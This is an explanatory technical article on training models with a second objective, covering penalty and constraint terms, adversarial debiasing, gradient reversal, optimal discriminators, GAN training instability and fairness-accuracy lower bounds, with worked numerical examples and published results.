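# Training a model on two targets at once: accuracy, a second signal, and adversarial or penalty terms

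## What does it mean to train a model on two targets?

Training a model on two targets means adjusting it to do its main task well while its outputs also meet a second requirement. An insurer may want a model that forecasts the cost of claims but produces prices that don't reveal a customer's gender. A software team may want automatic bug fixes that pass the tests and, ideally, look as if a colleague wrote them. The *main target* is what the model is primarily meant to predict or achieve, measured by accuracy or task reward. The *second target* is the additional signal used in training. One model can sometimes satisfy both fully, but often someone has to decide how much of one target to give up for the other.

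### From one loss to two

*Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, introduces ordinary training with the example of telling electrons from protons by the energy they deposit in a detector. A simulator supplies many deposits with the correct labels, 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. The model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A *loss* measures how wrong each prediction is. One example is the squared error, (label − prediction)². Training is the search for parameters that make the average loss over the training examples small.

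The usual search method is gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the average loss, one slope per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction, and then the computer works out the gradient again:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

This only works if the loss changes smoothly with the parameters. A count of mistakes doesn't, so classifiers usually train on a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label. The loss also determines what the model estimates. Under squared error, the best prediction for an input is the *conditional mean*, the average label among all cases with that input. If 30% of the deposits with a certain pattern come from protons, the ideal output for that pattern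 is 0.3.

A second target enters through a second term:

total loss = main loss + λ × second term

The weight λ sets how much the second term counts against the first. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each step blends the move that would reduce the main loss with λ times the move that would reduce the other term. The rest of the procedure stays as it was, which is a large part of the appeal. (Reinforcement learning maximises a reward instead of minimising a loss, but a second term can join a reward in the same way.)

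Papers define the weight on the second term differently, so anyone comparing weights across papers has to check which definition each one uses. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, write the objective as the error rate plus λ times a measure of unfairness. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, multiply the main loss by 1−λ and the second term by λ, so that the weights add up to one. A weight of λ in the second form corresponds to λ/(1−λ) in the first, so 0.1 becomes 1/9 and 0.5 becomes 1.

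Extra loss terms are much older than two-target training. Statisticians have long added a penalty for large parameters to stop a model from fitting the quirks of its training data. That penalty is meant to improve results on the main target, whereas in two-target training people usually want the second target for its own sake.

### Matching, resembling, being independent

In some problems, every example comes with a second answer that the model should match case by case. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from both the correct labels and the outputs of a larger model. Those outputs hold more information than the labels. Given a photo of a BMW, the larger model may assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio helps show which things look alike. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*,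 trained on a weighted average of two losses, one against the labels and one against the larger model's probabilities. In an early test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors, while a smaller one made 146 when trained normally and 74 when it also had to match the large network. A second target can therefore help with the main one, at least when it comes from a better model.

In other problems, the second target has no single correct answer. A buggy program has many acceptable repairs, so a model's patches should resemble human patches in distribution, for example by being about as short and as varied, but they don't need to match one programmer's patch token by token. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train language models toward this goal by rewarding fixes that pass the tests and that a second model classifies as human-written.

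A model can resemble a source overall without matching its individual decisions. Suppose a loan officer turns down 30% of applications. A model that turns down 30% at random has the same rejection rate, but it makes the same decision as the officer in only 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Researchers use "agreement" for both kinds of similarity, but a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the other.

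When the goal is independence, the model's outputs should carry no information about the second signal. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki, 2022) uses the example of car insurance, where European law forbids insurers to set prices by gender. Deleting the gender column isn't enough, because a car's colour and model, combined with the driver's occupation, can act as a proxy for gender, and a model trained only on claims will use any pattern that lowers the loss.

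The strictest common version of independence is *demographic parity*, which requires the same distribution of predictions for every group. For yes/no decisions, Konstantinov and Lampert measure the shortfall as the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. If a lender approves 40% of men and 25% of women, the gap is 0.15. A looser version, *equalized odds*, requires independence only among people with the same true outcome. Grari and colleagues illustrate the difference with young drivers who have more claims than older ones. Demographic parity would give both age groups the same average price, so older drivers would generally pay more than they cost the insurer, while equalized odds would let prices follow actual claims.

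A model's output can disagree with the gender column and still depend on it. If the column has two values and the model always names the wrong one, reversing its output gives the correct gender on every row.

### Penalties, constraints and adversaries

A *penalty* is a term in the training loss that grows as the model gets further from the second goal, such as λ times the approval gap above. The model can still miss that goal by any amount, as long as doing so lowers the main loss by at least as much as it raises the penalty.

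A *constraint* is a stated level that the trained model must reach: make the main loss as small as possible, subject to an approval gap of at most 0.05. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for constraints wherever a requirement is non-negotiable, and accept penalties for softer preferences. Their case rests partly on legibility. A weight of 0.3 tells nobody what gap the finished model will have, while a constraint names the gap outright. (Fixed weights also have mathematical failings, which bear on how to set the balance.)

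Both devices need some way to measure the second goal. The approval gap has a simple formula. "Looks like a human patch" has none, and a continuous price might reveal gender through a pattern that no one thought to write down. An *adversary* supplies the missing measurement. It is a second model that trains together with the first, and the first model's loss falls when the adversary does badly. For independence, the adversary predicts the attribute from the main model's output. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, wanted particle classifiers whose output would not depend on uncertain settings in the physics simulation, and used

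total loss = main loss − λ × adversary's loss

The adversary's loss has a minus sign because the aim is for the adversary to predict the attribute poorly, which gives it a high loss. Training updates the two models in turn. When the second target is resemblance to a reference source, the adversary is a *discriminator*, which estimates whether an output came from the main model or from that source. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced discriminators to train a model whose only target was to imitate a set of real data.

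In two-target training, the adversary is a learned opponent with its own parameters, and it changes neither the inputs nor the training data. The word "adversarial" has other meanings in related work. According to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), "adversarial training" first meant training a model on deliberately perturbed inputs to make it robust against them. In the classic demonstration of such inputs, faint noise was added to pictures of buses, dogs and pyramids, and an image classifier labelled all of them ostriches. Konstantinov and Lampert use "adversary" for someone who corrupts part of the training data.

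### The Pareto frontier

Often no single model is best on both goals. One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of trade-offs that no available model dominates. Wegel, So and colleagues (2025), in *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, define a model as being on the frontier if any alternative that lowers one error must raise another.

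In a simple example, model A has 90% accuracy and 60% agreement, model B has 88% and 75%, and model C has 87% and 70%. C is dominated because B is better on both targets, so there is no reason to use C. Choosing between A and B requires a judgment about how much each target matters, which mathematics can't provide. The frontier also depends on which models are available, since a larger or more flexible class of models can contain trade-offs that a smaller class lacks.

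In practice, researchers train several models with different values of λ and plot the results. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with an unusual second target. Several standard methods score how much each input feature influenced a network's output, but their scores often conflict, so the team trained networks to make two of the methods agree. On a dataset about electricity, this raised agreement and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The team could not say that its models lay on the Pareto frontier, and the same caution applies to most curves of this kind. A measured curve shows what one training method reached, and a better method might improve on both goals at once. The weighted sum is also limited. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) notes that it finds only frontier points on the convex hull, so no value of λ reaches a part of the frontier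 that curves inward.

### A worked example with squared error

Suppose a model predicts ratings for films. The main target is what viewers give a film and the second target is what critics give it. For films with a certain set of features, viewers average 7 and critics average 5. Training uses squared error with weights 1−λ and λ, so the expected loss of a prediction f is

(1−λ)(f − 7)² + λ(f − 5)² + a constant

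The constant comes from the scatter of individual ratings around their averages, which no prediction can remove. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

2(1−λ)(f − 7) + 2λ(f − 5) = 0, which gives f = (1−λ) × 7 + λ × 5

So the best prediction is the weighted average of the two conditional means. At λ = 0.1 it is 6.8, which is 0.2 away from the viewers' average and 1.8 away from the critics' average.

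To cover all films at once, let D be the mean squared gap between the two conditional means. The prediction moves a fraction λ of the way from viewers to critics, and squaring the remaining distances gives the *excess error* on each target, meaning the error beyond what the best predictor for that target alone would make:

excess error on the main target = λ²D

excess error on the second target = (1−λ)²D

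If the gap is 2 points for every film, D = 4 and the numbers come out as follows.

| λ | Prediction when viewers average 7 and critics 5 | Excess error, main target | Excess error, second target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| 0.25 | 6.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 3.24 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 4 | 0 |

A weight of λ = 0.1 removes 19% of the excess disagreement with the critics (from 4 to 3.24) and adds 0.04, or 1% of D, to the error on the main target. The main loss is flat near its lowest point, so the first small move away adds almost no error. The trade-off gets steadily worse as λ grows, and by λ = 0.5, a further small step adds as much error on the main target as it removes on the second.

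The 1% is a share of D, not a 1% rise in error. If individual viewers' ratings have a variance of 3, the main squared error rises from 3 to 3.04, or about 1.3%. If the ratings varied more, the same move would be harder to notice.

All this assumes squared error, the same mix of inputs for both targets, a model flexible enough to reach the weighted average at every input, and enough data to find it. Wegel and colleagues derive the weighted average under similar conditions, and they point out that a good compromise may need a more flexible model than either task needs alone. A small model might be able to fit viewers alone or critics alone well, but not the weighted average of the two.

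Yes/no decisions behave differently because they have no halfway answer. Suppose that for some input the main label is 1 in 90% of cases and the second label is 1 in only 5%. If the loss counts mistakes, the best decision stays at 1 until λ, the weight on the second label, reaches about 0.47, and is 0 above that.

The formulas also apply only to matching. A model that has to resemble a source, or be independent of an attribute, has no fixed second answer to move toward, so D is undefined. For independence, the drop in accuracy on the main target depends on how much the information that predicts that target also reveals the attribute.

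## How does an adversarial term work?

An insurer can use an adversary to keep gender out of its prices. The pricing model calculates a price from a customer's details, and the adversary uses that price to estimate the probability that the customer is a woman. If the adversary does better than guessing, the prices carry information about gender, and training changes the pricing model so that the adversary does worse.

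### One training step

The two models take turns. In the algorithm of Louppe and colleagues, a round of training goes as follows:

1. The main model processes a small batch of examples, and the adversary receives its outputs together with the true value of the attribute.
2. With the main model frozen, the adversary's parameters move a little way in the direction that lowers its loss. The algorithm can repeat these two steps several times on fresh batches.
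3. With the adversary frozen, the main model's parameters move in the direction that lowers its own loss minus λ times the adversary's loss.

The last step works because the adversary is a smooth function of the price. The computer can calculate how a slightly higher price for one customer would change the adversary's loss, and how a small change in each parameter of the pricing model would change that price. Multiplying these two rates of change gives the adversary's contribution to the gradient.

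Suppose that half of the customers are women. An adversary that always predicts a 50% chance that a customer is a woman has a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If it can use the prices to predict each customer's sex with 80% confidence, and it is right 80% of the time, its loss falls to 0.50. Removing that information from the prices would raise the adversary's loss by 0.19, which lowers the combined loss as long as the pricing model's own loss rises by less than 0.19λ.

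Louppe and colleagues write the procedure as a single minimax problem:

min over the main model, max over the adversary, of (main loss − λ × adversary's loss)

The adversary affects only the subtracted term, so the inner maximum is reached by the adversary with the lowest loss. The outer minimum is reached by the main model that does best against that adversary. A solution is a saddle point, where neither model can do better by changing only its own parameters.

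The inner maximum matters because the main model could easily beat a fixed adversary. If the adversary has learned that high prices go to men, the pricing model could reverse the pattern. The adversary's confident predictions would then be wrong, and its loss would rise far above 0.69. But the prices would reveal gender as clearly as before, and the adversary would only have to flip its answers. The best possible adversary never has a loss above 0.69, and reaches 0.69 only when the prices carry no information about gender.

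### Gradient reversal

Taking turns requires a special training loop. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) trained everything in one ordinary pass. They wanted an image classifier that could learn from labelled images of one kind, such as synthetic images, and work on unlabelled images of another, such as photographs. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation, which feeds two branches. One branch predicts the label, and the other, the adversary, predicts which kind of image it was. If the adversary can't distinguish the two kinds, the label branch is more likely to work on both.

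Between the representation and the adversary they placed a *gradient reversal layer*. On the way forward it passes the numbers on unchanged. On the way back, when the computer works out the gradients, it multiplies them by −λ:

R(x) = x, going forward

dR/dx = −λ, going back

No mathematical function has both properties, because a function that returns x has a slope of 1. Ganin and Lempitsky call the two equations "incompatible". The method still works because training software computes outputs and gradients by separate rules, and a programmer can set each rule freely.

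Suppose the label loss has a slope of 0.6 with respect to one parameter of the representation, the adversary's loss has a slope of 0.4, and λ = 0.5. Training to reduce both losses would use a gradient of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. With the reversal, the gradient is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the parameter still moves in the direction that helps the label branch, but only half as far. The adversary's own parameters come after the reversal layer and receive their normal gradient, so λ doesn't slow the adversary's learning. Implementations differ in where they apply λ. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the layer only multiplies the gradient by −1.

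The main model doesn't have to be a neural network. *Fair Adversarial Gradient Tree Boosting* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019) uses decision trees, which have no smooth parameters to adjust. The method adds one small tree at a time, and each new tree fits the corrections that the current predictions need. The adversary, a small neural network, supplies a second set of corrections, which the method multiplies by λ and subtracts from the first. Computing this second set requires only the slope of the adversary's loss with respect to each prediction.

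### Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's three terms

Subtracting the adversary's gradient doesn't guarantee that a step makes the adversary worse, because the main task may pull harder in the opposite direction. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, added a term to rule this out. Let g be the gradient of the prediction loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the main model's parameters. Each update moves the parameters in the direction opposite to

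g − proj_h g − αh

Here g is the gradient from ordinary training, and proj_h g is the part of g that lies along h. Subtracting that part leaves an update that, for small steps, doesn't affect the adversary's loss. The term αh then raises that loss, and α sets how strongly.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with g = (3, 4), h = (1, 0) and α = 1. Without the projection, the model moves against (2, 4), which helps the adversary by lowering its loss at a rate of 2. With the projection, it moves against (−1, 4), which raises the adversary's loss at a rate of 1. The prediction loss still falls, but at a rate of 13 instead of 22. The projection removes the component of g along h whatever its sign, so it also discards movement from the main task that would have raised the adversary's loss.

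The same update can work for several definitions of fairness, because the adversary's input determines what information the main model must keep out of its predictions. Besides demographic parity and equalized odds, Zhang and colleagues cover *equal opportunity*, which compares only people with one chosen true outcome. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) illustrates equal opportunity with a model that recognises three of six high-earning women (50%) but 86% of high-earning men.

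| Definition | What must carry no information about the group | What the adversary receives |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The prediction | The prediction |
| Equalized odds | The prediction, among people with the same true outcome | The prediction and the true outcome |
| Equal opportunity | The prediction, among people with one chosen outcome | The prediction, for those people only |

For equalized odds, the adversary receives the true outcome along with the main model's prediction, so the main model can't remove what the outcome itself reveals. In the census data that Zhang and colleagues used for testing, about 85% of the high earners are men, so the adversary can infer a lot about a person's sex from income alone. The main model can raise the adversary's loss only by removing any further information about sex from its predictions.

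The adversary always has to receive the model's probability rather than its final yes/no decision, because the decision provides no useful gradient for training the model.

A small simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows how an adversary changes what the main model learns. Each person belongs to group 0 or group 1, and the inputs are the group r and a measurement u that tends to be one unit higher in group 1. Ordinary training gave roughly equal positive weights to both inputs, 0.7u + 0.7r. With an adversary for demographic parity, the model learned 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels the advantage that group 1 gets through u. Deleting r from the data would have left that advantage in place, so here the model's predictions can be independent of the protected attribute only if that attribute is an input.

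### Results on census incomes

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records. They used simple variants of logistic regression for both the main model and the adversary, and aimed for equalized odds between women and men.

| | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
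| Overall accuracy | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| False positive rate, women | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| False positive rate, men | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate, women | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| False negative rate, men | 36.7% | 43.5% |

A false positive is a lower earner whom the model labels as a high earner, and a false negative is the reverse. The adversary brought the two groups' false positive rates to within about one percentage point of each other, and did the same for their false negative rates. Neither gap was statistically significant. Overall accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

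The false negative rates became equal almost entirely because the model got worse at recognising high-earning men. The model without an adversary recognised 325 of the 590 high-earning women in the test data, and the model with one recognised 327. For high-earning men, the number fell from 2,062 to 1,840. Accuracy, however, dropped more for women (from 92.9% to 89.4%) than for men (from 82.6% to 82.1%), because the new model wrongly labelled another 193 women as high earners. Whether that harms them depends on the use, since a false positive might mean a loan or a tax audit. Under equalized odds, the new model still labelled a larger share of men than women as high earners (22% and 12%, compared with 25% and 8% before).

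The comparison uses one training run with the adversary and one without, which is weak evidence for a method whose results can vary a lot from run to run.

### Giving up accuracy to gain significance

In Louppe and colleagues' physics experiment, a less accurate classifier was more useful. Particle colliders produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. The classifier had to pick out jets from W bosons, which could be a sign of an unknown heavy particle, among a much larger number of ordinary jets. Other proton collisions at the same moment, called pileup, add stray particles and change how the jets look. Pileup varies with the collider's running conditions, so the classifier's output should not depend on it.

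The team simulated an extreme version in which events had either no pileup or an average of 50 extra collisions. They trained the adversary to distinguish the two cases from the classifier's score, using only ordinary jets. They used only ordinary jets because physicists look for new particles by counting the events that pass the classifier's threshold and comparing the count with what ordinary jets alone would produce. If the share of ordinary jets that pass depends on pileup, the expected count is uncertain, and an excess of events is weaker evidence.

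A simplified formula for the strength of the evidence is

significance ≈ s / √(b + σ²)

where s is the number of W jets that pass, b is the number of ordinary jets that pass, and σ is the uncertainty in b due to pileup. With invented numbers, a sharp classifier might pass 60 W jets and 36 ordinary ones with σ = 8, for a significance of 60/√100 = 6. A less accurate one might pass 54 and 45 with σ = 2, which gives 54/√49 = 7.7. It makes more mistakes of both kinds, but physicists know better how many mistakes to expect.

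In the experiment, the best significance at any threshold was about 7 without the adversary. At λ = 10 it rose to about 7.8, averaged over five runs, even though the classifier was less accurate. At λ = 500 it fell again because the classifier had lost too much accuracy. Accuracy was the main training target, but the physicists cared about significance, so they had a reason to prefer one λ over another. Few applications have such a clear measure for choosing λ.

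The attribute can also be continuous, like the energy scale of a detector. In another simulation by Louppe and colleagues, the adversary output a probability curve over the possible values, built from five bell curves. The classifier first became less accurate as it became less dependent on the attribute, then regained some accuracy by learning patterns that didn't depend on it.

### The optimal discriminator

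When the second goal is agreement with a reference source, such as human programmers, the adversary is a discriminator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out what a perfect one would answer. Take one possible output, which the reference source produces with probability ρ and the main model with probability π. The discriminator sees equally many examples from both and answers D, its probability that the output came from the reference. It earns log D when that is true and log(1 − D) when it isn't, so for this output it should maximise

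ρ log D + π log(1 − D)

At the maximum the slope is zero:

ρ/D − π/(1 − D) = 0, which gives D = ρ/(ρ + π)

If programmers write a certain patch 3 times in 1,000 and the model writes it once in 1,000, the discriminator's best estimate of the probability that a programmer wrote it is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Bayes' rule gives the same result, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the optimal discriminator as the Bayes classifier for telling two samples apart. When the model writes every patch as often as programmers do, the best estimate is always 1/2.

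Putting the optimal D back into the discriminator's objective and adding up over all outputs gives

2 × JS(ρ, π) − log 4

JS is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how far apart two distributions are by comparing each with their average. It is zero only when they are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they have no outputs in common. Suppose half of the human patches are short and half are long, while 90% of the model's patches are short. The divergence is then 0.102. It falls to 0.021 if the model moves to 70% short, and to zero at 50%. So a model that trains against a perfect discriminator is reducing a statistical distance, and the discriminator computes that distance from examples when there is no formula for ρ or π.

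The same holds for independence. Louppe and colleagues show that the best adversary's loss equals the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once the output is known. Subtracting this from the original uncertainty gives the *mutual information*, the amount that the output reveals about the attribute. Up to a constant, the minimax problem therefore becomes

main loss + λ × mutual information between output and attribute

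which is an ordinary penalty. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, reach the same result for representations. With two groups of equal size, the mutual information is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' outputs, so adversaries for agreement and for independence measure the same thing. They only compare different pairs of distributions.

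### Why training is unstable

These results assume that the adversary reaches its optimum, which never happens in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues note that fully training the discriminator before each update of the main model would take too much computing and cause overfitting on a limited dataset. In their experiments, the discriminator took one step for each step of the main model. Louppe and colleagues leave open whether their algorithm converges when the adversary takes only a limited number of steps.

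A weak adversary underestimates how much the outputs reveal, and its gradient can misdirect the main model's training. Moyer and colleagues think this explains many of the failures. When they reran an earlier adversarial method, the two models got stuck with the adversary doing badly, although a newly trained adversary could still detect the attribute. They suggest training the adversary for longer.

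In image generation, training the discriminator more makes the generator's updates worse. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, froze a partly trained generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images looked remarkably good. A perfect discriminator's output is flat around every image it sees, so a slightly better fake still scores zero and the generator gets no gradient. Under the original objective, the gradient is proportional to D, the discriminator's score for the fake, so at D = 0.01 only 1% of it remains. Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed an alternative objective that keeps 99% of the gradient in that case, but Arjovsky and Bottou found that its updates become very unstable as the discriminator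 improves.

The two recommendations are compatible. Arjovsky and Bottou's argument applies when the two sets of outputs hardly overlap, which is typical of images with thousands of pixels. An insurance price is a single number, and men's and women's prices overlap heavily, so no adversary could separate them perfectly. Training the adversary more is therefore safer when its input is a single score than when its input is an image or a large representation.

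Even a well-matched pair can fail to settle, because each model changes the problem that the other is solving. In ordinary training the loss is a fixed landscape and every small step can go downhill. Here the landscape shifts whenever the adversary learns something. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to two numbers. The reference source always produces 0, the model always produces θ, and the discriminator gives each output x a score of ψx, where a higher score means that x more likely came from the model. The only solution is θ = ψ = 0. In the simplest version of the game, with a step size of 0.5, both numbers change at once:

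new θ = θ − 0.5ψ

new ψ = ψ + 0.5θ

| Step | Model's output θ | Discriminator's slope ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.38 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 1.50 |
| 5 | −1.19 | 1.28 |

The model moves toward 0 as it should, but when it arrives, the discriminator's slope is near its steepest and pushes the model past 0. The discriminator then has to reverse, and the cycle starts again. Mescheder and colleagues prove that when the two update simultaneously, each step takes them further from the solution, whatever the step size. When the two took turns, they circled the solution without getting any closer. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because even infinitely small steps would trace a perfect circle.

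The cycle arises because nothing makes the discriminator's scores flatten out once the model is right. One remedy is a *gradient penalty*, an extra term in the discriminator's loss that grows with the steepness of its scores. Mescheder and colleagues prove that it makes training converge from starting points close to the solution. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) combines such penalties with a loss that compares real and generated images in pairs. On a test set with 1,000 kinds of image, training diverged early when the penalty covered only real images, but was stable when it covered generated images too. The generator then produced all 1,000 kinds, compared with 693 with the older loss. Imitation was that generator's only target, so the result doesn't show how well the remedy works when a model also has another task.

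Instability remains common in two-target training. Zhang and colleagues called their method "touchy". At first it got stuck in poor solutions that were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They fixed this by raising α with the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the main model's step size. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) compared fairness methods across 45,079 training runs. The results of adversarial debiasing were scattered, and changing its weight gave little control over them, even with gradient reversal. But another adversarial method, which works on the representation and also has to reconstruct the input from it, had the steadiest fairness scores in the benchmark.

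*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports that, after adversarial debiasing on the same census data that Zhang and colleagues used, the gap in positive predictions between women and men was 16.3 ± 7.5 percentage points. Han and colleagues measured a gap of 16.7 ± 0.7 points for a model with no fairness term. The two studies may have prepared the data differently, but the adversary seems to have made the gap less predictable while leaving its average almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' near-equal error rates probably depended heavily on careful tuning.

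The safe range of weights can also be narrow. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) tests an adversary in a recommender system. A weight of 0.001 improved fairness considerably and reduced overall recommendation quality by 2.1%. At 0.01 every measure was worse, and at 0.1 training became unstable and both accuracy and fairness fell further. In a true trade-off, the heavier weights should at least have improved fairness more.

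Some researchers now add a second penalty in case the adversary fails. *FairITR* (2026) trains rules that choose a treatment for each patient, with an adversary to keep the choices independent of a sensitive attribute. Its fairness guarantee holds only at the exact optimum, so the method also penalises the covariance between the model's outputs and the attribute. This penalty responds only to differences between the groups' average outputs, but because its formula is fixed, it still works to reduce those differences when the adversary gives the model poor guidance.

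## How much accuracy must the second goal cost?

A fairer model can be less accurate for two reasons. Some of the lost accuracy may be unavoidable, because no model with the same information could be as fair and more accurate. The rest comes from the method, for example from an adversary that gave the main model a poor training signal.

### The best possible trade-off

Even an ideal model makes mistakes when its inputs don't settle the answer. If 70% of applicants with the same details repay their loans, the best yes/no prediction for them is "yes", and it is wrong 30% of the time. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to fairness by using each person's probability of a positive label to estimate the lowest error that any classifier could have at each level of unfairness. If a trained model's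 error is above the minimum for its level of unfairness, the difference is the error that its method added.

The most accurate classifier at a given level of unfairness uses a different threshold for each group. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants and approves more people in the first. Rejecting someone with a 55% chance of repaying adds 0.1 expected mistakes (0.55 instead of 0.45), while rejecting someone with a 95% chance adds 0.9. The lender can therefore narrow the gap with the fewest extra mistakes by first reversing decisions on applicants whose chance of repaying is closest to 50%. If the lender minimises the error rate plus 0.1 times the approval gap, the threshold rises from 50% to 60% for the first group and falls to 40% for the second.

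Real datasets rarely include true probabilities. For the Adult census data, Sharma and colleagues used probabilities from a logistic regression model instead, and the resulting curve still lay below the errors of all the methods they compared. But if those probabilities are wrong, the curve is wrong too. Limited data also lowers accuracy. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study how closely a designer can approach the frontier with a finite sample, and find that the shortfall affects the groups unequally.

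### A lower bound for every method

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit on accuracy under demographic parity, which requires a model's predictions to be independent of group. If the predictions are yes/no, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive.

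The proof uses total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For yes/no answers, it is the difference between the two shares of "yes". Let b₀ and b₁ be the two groups' base rates, p₀ and p₁ the shares the model labels positive, and e₀ and e₁ its error rates.

1. By the triangle inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route: |b₀ − b₁| ≤ |b₀ − p₀| + |p₀ − p₁| + |p₁ − b₁|.
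2. Each mistake changes the number of positives in a group by one. The predicted share can therefore differ from the true share by no more than the error rate, so |b₀ − p₀| ≤ e₀ and |p₁ − b₁| ≤ e₁.
3. Independence means that p₀ = p₁, so the middle term is zero. What remains is e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

Suppose that 50% of one group and 20% of another would repay a loan, and that a model must approve the same share of each group. If it approves 20% of both, it wrongly rejects at least 30% of the first group. If it approves 50% of both, it wrongly approves at least 30% of the second. At 35%, it makes errors on at least 15% of each group. Whatever the shared approval rate, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more.

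The overall error rate can be much lower if one group is small. If the second group is a tenth of the population, approving half of each group could produce an overall error of 3%, with every mistake in the second group. A model with perfect information can reach the bound using the procedure in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), which starts with perfectly accurate decisions and switches some until the groups' selection rates are equal.

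The bound is zero when the base rates are equal. It also shrinks if some dependence is acceptable, because the middle term then stays in the inequality:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁| − |p₀ − p₁|

In the loan example, allowing an approval gap of 10 points lowers the bound from 30 points to 20, and allowing a gap of 30 points lowers it to zero. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) points out that the bound is also zero under equalized odds. A perfect model already meets that requirement because it gives the same answer to everyone with the same true outcome.

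### The bound and the measured cost

Zhao and Gordon tested an adversary on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women are high earners. The bound under full independence is therefore 19.7 points. The table gives their results in percentage points, along with the bound for each model's actual gap.

| Adversary's weight | Gap in positive predictions | Lower bound on summed error rates | Actual summed error rates | Overall error |
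|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 18.9 | 0.8 | 27.5 | 15.7 |
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 0.7 | 27.8 | 15.9 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 28.6 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.5 | 29.5 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 16.9 | 36.0 | 20.1 |

Even without an adversary, the errors added up to more than 19.7 points. The theorem only sets a minimum for the total error, so it doesn't prove that independence must reduce accuracy on this dataset. In practice, a weight of 5 removed most of the gap and raised the overall error by 0.9 points.

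Going from 5 to 50 was a poor bargain: the error rose by another 3.5 points and the gap hardly changed. Most of that loss was avoidable. Women make up about a third of the data, so changing the weight-5 model's decisions for 3.2% of women would have closed the gap completely and added at most about one point to the overall error. (This requires knowing each person's gender when making the decision.)

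The loss in accuracy also varies between datasets. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026), halving the dependence on the protected attribute lowered accuracy by about 2% on Adult, but by nearly 33% on another dataset.

### A linear example

For numerical predictions, a small example shows exactly how much accuracy the penalty removes. Let the main target y and the attribute z each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6. The model sees both, so without a penalty it would predict y perfectly. Training minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared covariance between the prediction and z.

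The cheapest way to lower the covariance by an amount c is to subtract cz from the prediction. This adds c² to the error and leaves a covariance of 0.6 − c, so the total loss is

c² + λ(0.6 − c)²

Setting the slope to zero gives c = 0.6λ/(1 + λ), and therefore

error = (0.6λ/(1 + λ))²

remaining covariance = 0.6/(1 + λ)

| λ | Error | Remaining covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
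| 9 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| No upper limit | 0.36 | 0 |

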